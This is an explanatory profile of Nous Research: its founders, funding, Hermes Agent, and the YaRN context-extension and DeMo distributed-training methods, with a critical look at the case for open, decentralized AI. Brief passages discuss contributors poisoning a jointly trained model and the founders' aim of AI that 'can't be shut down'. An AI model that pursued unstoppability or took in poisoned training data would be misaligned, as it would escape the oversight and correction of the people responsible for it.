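# The founders of Nous Research: Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Teknium and Shivani Mitra

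## Who founded Nous Research and who does what

Nous Research is an American company that builds open-source AI. It began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Twitter, GitHub and Discord, and it became a company in 2023. Its four cofounders are Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra and a developer who publishes under the pseudonym Teknium. Its products include Hermes, a series of language models that dates from 2023, and Hermes Agent, a program it released in February 2026.

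A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text over a very large body of writing, and what it learns is stored in a long list of numbers called weights. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is said to have open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access instead. A model that has had only its initial training is called a base model. It only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is the further training that shapes how a model answers. The most common form is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Nous started by fine-tuning models that larger companies had released, such as Meta's Llama.

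An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model can search the web, run code, edit files or send a message, then look at the result and decide what to do next. Developers call this software a harness. Hermes Agent is one, and the user chooses which model runs inside it.

### From a Reddit post to a company

Quesnelle came to the group through a hobby. In the interview *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (March 2025), he said that he grew up on Choose Your Own Adventure novels, thinks he is a terrible creative writer, and was trying to get language models to write such stories for him. He was limited by their context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The best model he had at the start could handle only 512 tokens. Llama raised that to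 about 2,000, still short for a branching story. While tinkering with Llama's code, he found a small change that doubled its context length, and he posted it on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines.

Bowen Peng, who had been working on a more advanced version of the same idea, saw the post and sent Quesnelle charts and data, and the two started to collaborate. Quesnelle then wrote about the work on Twitter, where Teknium, already a known figure among developers of open models, invited him to join a private Discord server. It had about 30 members, whose names Quesnelle recognised, and he compared it to a "secret club of AI researchers". That server became the Nous Research Discord, which the group later opened to the public.

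This explains more about how Quesnelle and Peng arrived than about how the group started. The Reddit post can't predate Meta's release of Llama in February 2023, but Malhotra told Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, that the volunteer group dates to 2022. *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself*, Yang's (2026) interview with Malhotra, includes a segment on how "two Discord friends" started Nous. The two accounts fit together if two friends gathered a server of volunteers, and Quesnelle and Peng joined them the next year, around the time the group became a company.

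After forming the company, the founders needed a purpose for it. They settled on being what Quesnelle called "the open AI accelerator", meaning that Nous would try to remove whatever kept people outside the big laboratories from using the technology. Context length was one such barrier. The next was the cost of training a model from scratch, which led Nous to work on distributed training, where one training run is spread over computers in many places.

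### The four founders

Quesnelle, who goes by emozilla online, is the engineer among the founders with the most documented career. He has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Michigan, according to a Chinese profile of the company by 茄子 (2026), *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*. The profile says he was previously director of software development at Intrepid Control Systems, which makes tools for testing the electronic networks inside cars, and lead engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure company.

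Long before Nous, Quesnelle kept a personal blog that shows the range of his work. He published a paper on Zcash, a cryptocurrency with "shielded" addresses meant to hide who paid whom and how much. He showed that an observer could still link certain payments in which coins went into shielded addresses and came out again, and he sent the Zcash company a draft before publishing. He found a flaw in a Michigan power utility's app that leaked customer information. He also maintained nds4droid, which runs Nintendo DS games on Android phones, wrote software to fly a drone from a PC, and worked out a way to schedule talks at a local science fiction convention with fewer clashes. Most of this involved taking a system apart to see how it works, and he has described the start of Nous similarly, saying he wanted to run a model on his own graphics card and step through the code line by line.

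He now speaks publicly mostly in long podcast interviews, where he is more diffident than his position would suggest. In March 2025 he called himself "only a light AI user" because, after 20 years of programming, the problems that still stumped him were ones that models tended to fail at too. He added that every claim about what AI can't do had been proved wrong in the previous five years, and that he expected the same to happen to this one within two or three more.

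Malhotra, online karan4d, does much of the talking for the company. Wikipedia's *Nous Research* entry listed him as head of behavior in June 2025. Wikipedia is weak evidence for a job title, but this one matches what he talks about. He discussed with Yang why every AI model now sounds the same and how to stop one from telling users "you're absolutely right". Malhotra was also the founder who explained the 2025 funding round to the press, including the company's use of a blockchain. He called the founding team "crypto native" but granted that AI researchers distrust cryptocurrency because it leaves "a lot of room for grift". He said the founders themselves had hesitated to add a blockchain until their research on distributed training worked.

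His manner is lighter than Quesnelle's. In August 2026 he demonstrated Hermes Agent to Yang's audience by using it to modify *Sonic Adventure 2*, a game from his childhood.

Teknium came to Nous from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He posts mainly on X, formerly Twitter, and had a following there before Nous was founded. Quesnelle remembered him as "kind of Twitter-famous" at the time of the Discord invitation. For the company's first years he led post-training, the work of turning other companies' base models into Hermes. He now describes himself as lead engineer of Hermes Agent.

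Quesnelle told the hosts of the podcast *Intelligent Machines* that the lead developer of Hermes Agent had no traditional programming background, and that Hermes had helped to teach that developer and had written large parts of its own code. TWiT's *What Makes Hermes Agent Stand Out?*, an AI-generated summary reviewed by a human, reports this without naming the developer. It is probably Teknium, given his description of his own role. Malhotra also discussed with Yang how Hermes became the biggest contributor to its own code.

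Shivani Mitra appears in lists of the four founders without a title, and no talk, interview or company page describing Mitra's work is easy to find.

Peng is not one of the four founders, although he and Quesnelle were working together before Quesnelle joined the Discord. By March 2025 Peng was chief scientist.

### The money, and the turn to Hermes Agent

Nous has raised about $160 million, and it was a rather different company at each of its two largest rounds. Schwartz put the early seed rounds at around $20 million, from Distributed Global, North Island Ventures and Delphi Ventures. In April 2025 Nous raised another $50 million, almost all of it from Paradigm, one of the largest cryptocurrency venture firms. The team then had about twenty people. Nous planned to spend much of the money on computing power and to train open models over the internet on spare capacity from many contributors,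 using the Solana blockchain to coordinate and pay them.

One of Schwartz's sources said the round gave Nous a "token valuation" of $1 billion. A token valuation prices a project's existing or planned cryptocurrency rather than shares in the company. Nous had not yet decided whether to create a token, and Malhotra said it might reward contributors in Solana's own currency.

Dina (2026) reports in *Nous Research raises $90M to take its Hermes AI agent to businesses* that Nous raised $90 million in its next round, in October 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* put the company's value at $1.5 billion, but Nous itself gave no figure. The earlier valuation was based on the price of a token, so comparing the two doesn't show that the company's value grew by half. The investors had also changed, and included Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft's venture arm M12, Y Combinator, Menlo Ventures, Union Square Ventures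 and Robot Ventures. Dillon Rolnick, by then chief executive, announced the round on the company's website, writing that "somehow, $90 million is modest in modern fundraising". The money is for Hermes for Businesses, a version of the agent meant to let a company choose models by price and purpose, keep its use of AI private and own the knowledge that builds up.

The change is due to Hermes Agent, which Nous released under the MIT licence, so anyone can use, alter or resell the code. It retains information about a user's projects between sessions and saves methods it has worked out as reusable "skills". It runs on an ordinary computer, and users can also message it through Telegram, Slack or WhatsApp. A desktop version followed on 3 June 2026, according to Product Hunt's *Nous Research* listing.

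Rolnick based the first sales pitch on price, in a 4 March 2026 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026). He called Anthropic's Claude "extraordinarily capable" but said that many people would pay a couple of dollars a day for an agent, not a hundred. He was vaguer about what the agent was for. When asked what newcomers should try first, he suggested whichever task takes up the most time and they least like doing. Nous ran a hackathon partly to get better answers from its users.

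By October, Nous counted more than 24 million clones, or copies, of the software's code. The *Journal* reported more than 22 million downloads. Neither number is a count of people, since one user can make many copies and automated systems make them too. Nous also estimates that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of all the tokens that language models process worldwide, a figure outsiders would struggle to check. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and ranks the applications that send them, provides better evidence of real use. In August, Yang described Hermes as the top personal agent and the top AI app overall on OpenRouter.

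Nous Research changed how it described itself as its product changed. In December 2025 its website introduced the company as a trainer of "world-class open source language models" and a builder of infrastructure for distributed training. By November 2026 the company put Hermes Agent first and called it the most widely used open-source harness in the world. Most of the eleven openings on its careers page also concern the agent, including work on a mobile app, the business version's roadmap, installation at customers' sites and measurement of how people use it. One job includes data pipelines for model training. None is for research on distributed training, although the company still lists its training network, Psyche, among its products.

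This creates a tension for a company that made its name by training models. Malhotra told Yang that he barely notices a difference in the agent's personality when he swaps one model for another, because the agent has gathered so much context about him. If so, the model is replaceable, and the models Nous trains have to compete for a place in its own product. Rolnick argued in March that the agent and the models help improve each other, because people use the agent for real work, which shows Nous where open models fall short, and Nous then aims its next round of post-training at those failures. That is plausible and could justify keeping both lines of work, but Nous has not yet shown publicly how much its models have gained from this process.

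### Who runs it

The chief executive has changed, so sources from different months name different people. A podcast in April 2024 described Malhotra as chief executive, and Wikipedia's entry gave Quesnelle the title in June 2025. The podcast Practical AI described Quesnelle as cofounder and chief technology officer on 21 May 2026, and TWiT gave him the same title in June. Rolnick was chief operating officer in the March 2026 interview and chief executive by 7 October.

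Nous does not appear to have published a date or a reason for the change. If Rolnick took over directly from Quesnelle, the change happened between 4 March and 21 May 2026, within three months of the agent's release, but Quesnelle may have given up the title earlier. Nous may have needed someone to run sales, hiring and fundraising once it had a product to sell to businesses, and Rolnick was already making the commercial case.

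The current division of work is clearer than how it came about. Rolnick handles the business and investors, Quesnelle the technology, and Teknium the agent's engineering. Malhotra works on the character of the models and makes the public case for the company. Nous describes its team as remote apart from a growing office in New York. It has advertised for its first dedicated office manager there, whose duties include assisting the founders.

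## What Quesnelle and Peng worked out

Quesnelle and Peng are known for two methods. The first, from 2023, lets an existing open model handle longer text. The second, from 2024, trains a model on machines that exchange far less data than usual. Both methods use an idea from signal processing, which is to break a complicated set of numbers into waves of different frequencies and treat some frequencies differently from others.

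### Why a model fails on long text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer relies on attention, an operation that compares every token with the others and scores how much each should count. These scores alone don't reflect the order of the tokens, so the model would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Developers therefore add positional embeddings, numbers that depend on each token's position in the text.

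Llama uses a type called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Attention represents each token as a list of numbers. RoPE takes these in pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. In the first Llama models, which use 64 pairs, the fastest comes full circle about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. When attention compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so RoPE records how far apart the tokens are.

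That should in principle work at any distance, but Llama, which Meta trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, broke down soon after that point. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, by Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta (2023), explains why. The attention score is a sum of waves, and training shapes that sum only for distances up to 2,048. Beyond that, the waves can add up to almost anything. In one example they fitted, the score stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the trained range and passed 8,000 outside it. A model given a question at position 3,000 can therefore fail even when the answer is at position 2,900. The nearby text is within range, but the tokens at the start are not, and their scores can outweigh the rest.

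More training on longer text barely helped. After more than 10,000 batches, the usable length had grown from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

### Halving the position numbers

Quesnelle divided every position number by two. Counting from zero, token 1 gets position 0.5 and token 3,000 gets position 1,500. The last of 4,096 tokens gets 2,047.5, so the whole text fits inside the range the model was trained on. Llama wasn't trained on half positions, but angles are continuous, and a half position falls between two that it was trained on. Chen and colleagues calculated that the worst possible score between trained positions is about 600 times smaller than the bound for positions outside the range.

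They measured the effect with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When they stretched the smallest Llama to 8,192 tokens by dividing positions by four, perplexity stayed below 20 with no further training, compared with more than 1,000 for the unmodified model. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, perplexity was 6.95, slightly better than the original model's 7.20 at its limit of 2,048 tokens.

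Quesnelle's account of the discovery needs some correction. In the March 2025 interview, he said halving was the trick in the Reddit post that led Peng to contact him. But their later paper, *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), credits that trick, known as linear scaling, to Chen's team and to a developer called kaiokendev, who published it at about the same time. *YaRN* credits Quesnelle, under his username emozilla, with a Reddit post about a different method, which builds on one that Peng had already posted as bloc97.

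A 2023 discussion among the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, shows the same order. In *Implement customizable RoPE*, the developer jxy listed kaiokendev, Chen's team and Peng as the sources for the new feature, and another user then added a link to Quesnelle's post. Quesnelle may well have found halving independently, since at least two others did. He also worked with kaiokendev and Enrico Shippole on LLongMA, a set of Llama models that used halving, but the contribution recorded as his own is dynamic scaling.

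The original trick divides positions by a fixed number, such as two, even in short texts that gain nothing from it. Quesnelle's dynamic scaling divides the current length of the text by the trained length and uses the result as the scaling factor, with a minimum of one. For a model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the factor is 1 at 1,500 tokens, which leaves positions unchanged, 1.5 at 3,072 tokens and 2 at 4,096. As the text grows, quality declines gradually instead of collapsing at a fixed point. Peng and Quesnelle found that the method worked especially well on models with no fine-tuning.

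### Peng's frequencies and YaRN

Linear scaling lowers every frequency in the position encoding by the same factor, including the high frequencies that distinguish a token from its immediate neighbours. The more developers extended a model's context, the harder it became to tell neighbouring positions apart. Peng and colleagues estimated that the method stopped working at about eight times the original length, even with fine-tuning.

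Peng's first answer was to slow the slowest hand by the full factor, leave the fastest alone and slow the ones in between by intermediate amounts. He called it "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory that helps explain which patterns neural networks find hard to learn. It changes only one constant, the base number from which RoPE derives all its speeds. The base is normally 10,000, and doubling the context raises it to about 20,200. As EleutherAI, an open research group, explained on its blog, this worked better than linear scaling on models without fine-tuning but worse on fine-tuned ones, because some of the middle hands still reached angles slightly outside the trained range.

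He fixed this by sorting the hands by how many full turns each makes within the trained length. In a model trained on 2,048 tokens, a hand that makes more than 32 turns, each taking fewer than 64 tokens, keeps its speed because training has already covered every angle it can take. A hand that never completes a turn is slowed by the full factor, because it points in a different direction at each position and longer text would push it to new angles. Hands in between get a blend of the two treatments. This version is called "NTK-by-parts".

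YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", also multiplies the attention scores by a number that grows with the stretch, so attention concentrates more on the highest-scoring tokens. For an eightfold stretch, this number is about 1.46. Peng and colleagues found the formula for it by fitting a curve to measurements on Llama models. The multiplication adds no computation when the model runs, because the software can build it into the rotations in advance.

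They used YaRN to extend the context window of two sizes of Llama 2 from 4,096 tokens to 131,072, in 600 steps of fine-tuning on passages half that long. On ten long documents, the smaller model's perplexity fell from 3.56 with 8,192 tokens of context to 2.37 with the full 131,072, so the extra text was helping somewhat. Training it took 384 hours of GPU time, whereas Chen's team had needed 640 to reach 16,000 tokens.

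The paper recommends YaRN as a replacement for linear scaling "with no downsides", and YaRN scored higher than linear scaling on all four benchmarks in the comparison. But models modified with YaRN were somewhat less accurate than the unmodified models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the smaller Llama 2 dropped from 43.8% to 41.7%. The original Llama, extended to 16 times its trained length, dropped further, from 35.7% to 30.0%. With linear scaling it scored 25.9%, close to guessing. NTK-by-parts without the attention adjustment scored 32.7%, so the adjustment may have lowered the exam score even though it improved perplexity.

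Other developers adopted the methods before the YaRN paper came out. Meta used Peng's NTK-aware scaling in Code Llama, its programming model, and Alibaba used dynamic scaling in Qwen 7B. *YaRN* appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024, and llama.cpp added the method as a built-in option. Llama 3's scaling also follows the by-parts pattern, with separate settings for high and low frequencies, as the configurations in Forgather's *long context experiments* show.

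Context lengths have since grown well beyond the 2023 results. *LongRoPE2* (2025) describes windows of 128,000 tokens as standard, and *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* (Arora, 2025) gives a figure of two million for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Developers still usually rescale positions, but they now follow this with more training on long documents.

The main criticism of YaRN is that it uses too little training. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) argues that methods with minimal training, including Peng's, fail even a simple test of finding one fact in a long text. Peng and colleagues had run a similar test, hiding a five-digit number in meaningless text, and YaRN beat the other scaling methods on it. But that comparison only went up to 32,000 tokens, and beating other methods that use little training is a modest standard. Perplexity is also weak evidence here,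 since a model can often predict the next word from the last few sentences. YaRN made long text readable with little training, but using all of it reliably seems to take more.

Researchers are still working on the problem that Quesnelle's Reddit post addressed. *Jet-Long* (2026) criticises methods that fix one scaling factor in advance, and instead adapts the factor to the current length while leaving nearby tokens unscaled. It calls extension without retraining the dominant way to deploy open models on long inputs.

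### Why training needs fast links

In the second project, Nous wanted to spread the work of training a model from scratch over many sites. After each batch of training text, the software calculates how the model's prediction error would change if each weight moved slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is called the gradient. A program called an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Many optimizers also keep a running total of past gradients, called momentum, in which older gradients gradually count for less. This keeps one unusual batch from moving the weights too far in the wrong direction.

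To speed up training, developers give each GPU its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The copies have to stay identical, so the GPUs average their gradients at every step, and a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model of about 1.2 billion weights, each GPU sends roughly 2.4 gigabytes per step. A good home connection, at 100 megabits per second, would take more than three minutes to send that much, and a training run can take tens of thousands of steps. Data centres avoid this delay by using links that Quesnelle put at 400 or 800 gigabits per second, thousands of times faster.

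### How DeMo works

Nous announced its work on the problem in August 2024 under the name DisTrO, for "Distributed Training Over-the-Internet". Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024), in *DeMo*, published an algorithm that November. DeMo stands for decoupled momentum, and each step works like this:

1. Each GPU computes a gradient from its own text and adds it to its own momentum. It does not average the gradient with the others, so the momenta drift apart.
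2. It cuts the momentum into blocks, typically of 64 by 64 numbers, and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. This rewrites the block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns, each with its own strength.
3. It picks the strongest patterns, for example 32 per block, and subtracts them from its momentum. The rest stays behind and keeps building up.
4. It sends the chosen patterns to the other GPUs. They all average the patterns, reverse the transform and make the same change to their weights, so the copies of the model stay identical.

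JPEG compresses images with the same transform, but it discards weak patterns. DeMo keeps them in the momentum, where a recurring pattern builds up until it is strong enough for the GPU to send.

Quesnelle credits the idea to Peng, who had worked in signal processing and wondered whether gradients would behave like audio. It took them about a year to get it right. They based the paper on three conjectures about how momentum behaves, offered no proof of them, and admitted that "a large leap of faith was needed".

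The third author, Diederik Kingma, is a cofounder of OpenAI and an author of Adam, the most popular optimizer. According to a footnote, he did the work as an independent researcher before joining Anthropic, so the paper was not a collaboration between Anthropic and Nous.

### How much it saves

Keeping 32 patterns out of 4,096 cuts the data sent by a factor of about 22 rather than 128, because each pattern must be sent with a label that identifies it. The reported totals work out to about 12 bytes per pattern, compared with 2 bytes for each number in an ordinary gradient.

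Peng and colleagues compared DeMo with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, by training OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.18 billion weights, and a smaller version with about 300 million. They trained each on 100 billion tokens with 64 GPUs. The results for the larger model include loss, which measures prediction error (lower is better), and scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

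| Method | Data sent per GPU per step | Reduction | Final loss | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,416.6 MB | none | 2.73 | 43% |
| DeMo, 32 patterns per block | 110.3 MB | 22 times | 2.63 | 48% |
| DeMo, 8 patterns | 27.6 MB | 88 times | 2.64 | 47% |
| DeMo, 2 patterns | 6.9 MB | 351 times | 2.71 | 44% |
| DeMo, 1 pattern | 3.4 MB | 702 times | 2.76 | 41% |

With two patterns per block, DeMo sent 351 times less data than AdamW and still did slightly better. It did worse only with one pattern per block. On the smaller model, larger blocks increased the reduction to about 2,800 times, but the loss was 3.16, compared with 2.98 for AdamW.

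The baseline probably explains part of the result, since it would be surprising if sending less information made training better. The original comparison used AdamW's suggested default settings. An expanded version of the paper, which cites work from October 2025, reports a search for the best AdamW settings on the 300-million-weight model. With those settings, AdamW did better than DeMo for the same number of updates. So the claim that DeMo matches or beats standard training does not hold against a well-tuned baseline, though DeMo still greatly reduces the data sent, with some loss of quality.

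DeMo compares better with other methods meant for slow connections. The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for a while before the sites combine their results. At similar levels of compression, DeMo consistently gave lower perplexity than DiLoCo. It also slightly outperformed PowerSGD, which compresses gradients differently. The expanded paper adds a convergence proof, but when compression is used, the guarantee includes an error term that longer training alone does not remove.

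### From the paper to Psyche

In December 2024 Nous tried the approach on a model of 15 billion weights, almost 13 times the size of OLMo-1B, and ran it for 11,000 steps. The company called the test successful, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025). It was an important test of whether the system could work at a larger scale, but the number of steps is little evidence of how good the model was. Nous then built Psyche, its training network, around DisTrO. In the published DeMo algorithm, machines exchange patterns at every step, whereas SiliconANGLE describes DisTrO as letting each machine train without coordinating that often.

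DeMo's use outside Nous is less clear. Wikipedia states that Meta and DeepSeek have used DeMo, the paper with Kingma, to create their models, but gives no details. Its editors may have confused DeMo with the work on context length, which Meta did use in Code Llama.

DeMo is also less suited to a network open to many contributors, such as thousands of home computers training one model together, because each machine has to download the patterns that all the others send. The savings in the table are for uploads, while downloads grow with the number of machines. With eight machines, a 128-fold saving on uploads becomes a 16-fold saving on downloads. In the 2024 design, 64 separate machines sending 32 patterns per block would each download about 7 gigabytes per step, nearly three times what a GPU sends in ordinary training. The expanded paper therefore says that DeMo is mainly for a small number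 of data centres, each using ordinary fast links internally.

The other constraint is memory, because every site needs enough fast memory to hold the whole model. Quesnelle acknowledged that a model with hundreds of billions of weights doesn't fit on a single server with eight top-end GPUs, and suggested treating two linked servers as one site. He was also interested in mixture-of-experts models, which have many specialised parts, because different sites might hold different parts. In March 2025 this was still an idea that Nous hoped to encourage researchers to work on.

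## The founders' case for open and decentralized AI

Quesnelle and Peng worked on distributed training because they worried about relying on large companies for open models. In 2023 a group like Nous could fine-tune a base model but couldn't make one, so it had to wait for a large company to train one and release the weights. In *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, Quesnelle called this dependence on a "benevolent third party". At the time there were only two or three such companies, chiefly Meta. He thought giving away something so expensive was "almost economically unsound", so any of them might stop, while the closed laboratories would carry on.

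Quesnelle described the same worry in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), a podcast episode from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. "What if we don't get Llama 4?" he asked. He called that an existential threat, because closed models would keep improving and open developers would be "dead in the water".

He then asked what stopped Nous from making Llama 4 itself. The obstacle was hardware, since Nous had neither 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs nor a data centre to connect them. Data was not a barrier, because companies had trained their text models on what was "basically just the internet". People in Nous's community wanted to lend their own GPUs, but only the ordinary internet connected them, so Nous could not use any method that needed faster links.

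Meta did release Llama 4, in April 2025, but that doesn't refute the argument that open developers need a credible way to train their own base models in case companies like Meta stop releasing theirs.

### Why a blockchain

A network of strangers' computers also needs coordination. Each machine needs information about which model it is training and what the others have done, and some participants may cheat. Quesnelle wanted this to work without a central server or a company running it. Cryptocurrency developers had already built a tool for this, the blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep and agree on without anyone in charge.

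Malhotra gave Schwartz two practical reasons for using crypto. It would pay people for lending their idle GPUs, so that they would do it "less as a donation but more as a transaction". It would also discourage participants from sending back bad data that could poison the model. He called crypto the only way to make such a large and democratic training run possible, though he granted that the field leaves room for "grift".

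Schwartz doubted whether the method could fully prevent poisoning and still be as efficient as training in one data centre. Blockchains have Byzantine fault tolerance, which means that the computers can agree on one record even if some of them fail or send false information. But agreement on what a participant sent doesn't show whether it was harmful. To check that, another machine has to repeat some of the work or test the result, which uses computing power. The risk of losing money may deter cheating, but rewards also attract people who would submit plausible but useless work to collect the fee.

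Nous planned to begin with participants who had access to data centres. This makes poisoning easier to manage but weakens the case for a blockchain, since a few known participants could sign a contract instead.

Quesnelle wants AI that no single country controls and that "exists nowhere and therefore can't be shut down or taken away", a protection that a contract couldn't provide. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* promises "censorship-resistant" training. The blockchain therefore serves a political purpose as well as a technical one. Malhotra has said that open source and crypto share ideals of transparency and respect for the individual.

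Control over what the network trains is less decentralized than the training itself. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate the runs "with no human intermediary", but Nous chooses the models and the datasets.

### Does Nous still depend on large companies?

Nous has relied on other companies' models to build its main ones. VentureBeat's *Nous Research just launched an API* describes Hermes 3 70B, the larger of the two models that Nous first sold access to, as built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Nous tried to become independent with Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights that it trained from scratch on Psyche's test network. Nous called this the largest distributed pre-training run ever, in both model size and amount of text.

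Nous then announced a move "from provability to performance". The plan still included making base models. Nous would run ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, to find the best mixture of public web text, code and mathematics. But for the next Hermes it chose Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Nous said this model reasoned and used tools better than the Llama series, and was small enough to run on a home GPU or a MacBook.

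Nous Research later released Hermes 4.3 under the slogan "Local Intelligence Globally Trained". The model handles up to 512,000 tokens, the same as ByteDance's, so it is probably the result of that plan. If so, Psyche's volunteers and partners supplied the post-training after ByteDance had done the expensive pretraining.

Nous formed more ties with other companies in 2026. It joined the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia set up around its open Nemotron models, and offered Nvidia's models through the Nous portal. In November it was advertising two free weeks of Hy4 flash, a model from the Chinese company Tencent.

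The founders could fairly answer that the situation has improved. When Quesnelle first worried about Meta, losing one company would have been a disaster. Now several companies release strong open models, and some have a sound business reason to do so. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so if releases stopped, open developers would still have the existing models, though these would become dated.

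According to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, a summary of his October 2025 interview, Quesnelle said that ethical arguments wouldn't bring mass adoption and that open models must match closed ones technically. On that view, it makes sense to start from the best base model available, whoever made it.

But he set out to build a different kind of safety. The open community is better protected because it has more benefactors, but they could still withdraw together, for example if the Chinese government told its companies to stop. With Consilience, Nous showed that it can train a fairly large model over the internet, but it has not yet shown that it can train one this way that people would choose over ByteDance's.

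### Quesnelle's forecasts and his view of the mind

Quesnelle expects AI to keep advancing, which makes these arguments more important. In March 2025 he said that within two to three years models would have "full agency", run experiments in the real world and reason better than the best humans about code and other subjects. On 11 June 2026 he spoke at a conference on AI and ministry, covered in Detroit Catholic's *Catholic thinkers, tech leaders tackle deep questions about AI and ministry*. He said that within a year and a half, models will probably be able to outperform anyone whose work is verifiable and quantifiable.

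His second forecast falls due in December 2027, within the first forecast's range of March 2027 to March 2028. The later claim is narrower, however. It covers only measurable work and compares AI with the person doing the job rather than with the best in the world.

Quesnelle's confidence comes partly from a theory about minds. He says researchers in the 1980s tried to build AI out of rules because they pictured intelligence as they thought it ought to be. He thinks most of what a brain does is intuition, the instant pattern recognition that lets someone catch a ball without calculating its path. In his view, brains and language models probably both store concepts as positions in a space with many dimensions, where "blue" might have a small value on a dimension for cold. Words convey only a small, compressed part of this to another person. He compares that to his own training method, in which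 machines exchange summaries because the whole gradient is too big to send.

On this account, reasoning is intuition applied in order. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it struggles to count the letters in a word in a single step. To show that people have the same trouble with longer texts, Quesnelle recited the opening of the Gettysburg Address and asked how many E's were in it. When a model writes out its steps, each extra token lets it do more calculation before it answers. Developers can reward the chains of steps that end in a correct answer. This works best where answers are easy to check, which probably explains why his 2026 forecast covers only measurable work.

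In the March 2025 interview, Quesnelle said that brains and models "give rise to equivalent phenomena", but not that they are the same thing. He was less careful at another point, saying that all our intelligence is reducible to matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that neural networks run on. His political argument depends only on the weaker claim. He reasons that if ordinary arithmetic can produce intelligence, nobody can ban it, and "the cat's out of the bag".

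### Is wide access safer than concentrated control?

Quesnelle's main fear is that a model will become good enough to improve itself and give its owner a lead nobody can close. He compares the owner's position to that of the United States after it built the atomic bomb. He thinks society can either lock the technology down and hope that whoever holds it is on the right side, or give everyone the same tools, as America did with firearms.

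Quesnelle distrusts the first option because it relies on someone's character. He complained that the head of Anthropic always seems to conclude that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should therefore build it. He also said that even a good person in charge could be hit by a bus.

Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, an unsigned essay from before the November 2024 US election, makes the same point by asking left-leaning readers to imagine Donald Trump controlling powerful AI and its licensing, and right-leaning readers to imagine Kamala Harris deciding what counts as truth, bias and misinformation. It also argues that people learn to cope with a technology by using it, and that the public would have been easier to fool with doctored pictures if Adobe and a few others had been the only owners of Photoshop in 2012.

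The essay's argument about leaks is weaker. Nous says that closed AI is a myth because no company can keep its secrets. It cites a hack of OpenAI's internal messages, a data leak at Anthropic and the leak of Miqu 70B, a model from the French company Mistral. Only the Miqu leak involved a model's weights. Imperfect security can also still delay a leak, which gives people time to prepare.

The essay also compares open models with Linux, whose developers find and fix flaws faster than private companies do. The comparison holds better for research than for fixing flaws. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but Quesnelle himself says of the numbers inside language models that "we don't know what any of these things inside mean". Developers who fix a flaw in an open model also can't make anyone delete the old copy. But outside scientists who have a model's weights can test it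 and take it apart, while with a closed model they need the company's permission.

The opposing case is mostly about the worst misuse. *Success without Dignity?*, an interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz outlined by Web Directions, lists uncontrollable misuse among the risks of open release, including models that help people make biological weapons. A company can cut off a customer who asks for such help, but nobody can cut off users once the weights are public. Guns are a poor comparison, because one person with a gun can't kill a million people, and other gun owners can't protect anyone from a disease.

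Nous answered in its essay that dangerous information is already in books and on search engines, and that celebrity cookbooks haven't produced many great chefs. That argument was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it gets less convincing as models improve, because a better model, unlike a cookbook, could look at a failed attempt and explain what went wrong. Quesnelle himself forecasts that AI will soon beat people at most work with checkable results, and a good deal of laboratory work has checkable results.

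Quesnelle proposes handling ordinary misuse with what he calls the dog rule. If your dog bites somebody, you are responsible, and he thinks the same should go for your AI. People who deploy AI would then have a strong reason to be careful, and no authority would have to work out every danger in advance. He accepts that some people will still do harm and that the police will have to find them.

The dog rule could work well for fraud or a botched automated trade. It can't do much about a catastrophe, because no court can make a person pay for one. It also requires an owner whom the law can find, which fits awkwardly with his aim of building AI that exists nowhere in particular. He could reply that the rule applies to whoever runs a model and not to the network that trained it, but a model on a private computer is hard to trace to anyone.

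Equal access may not produce equal power either. Two people can download the same weights, but only one of them may be able to afford to run a million copies. Open weights are very valuable because they stop a company from keeping the technology to itself, but they leave most of the advantage with whoever owns the most chips.

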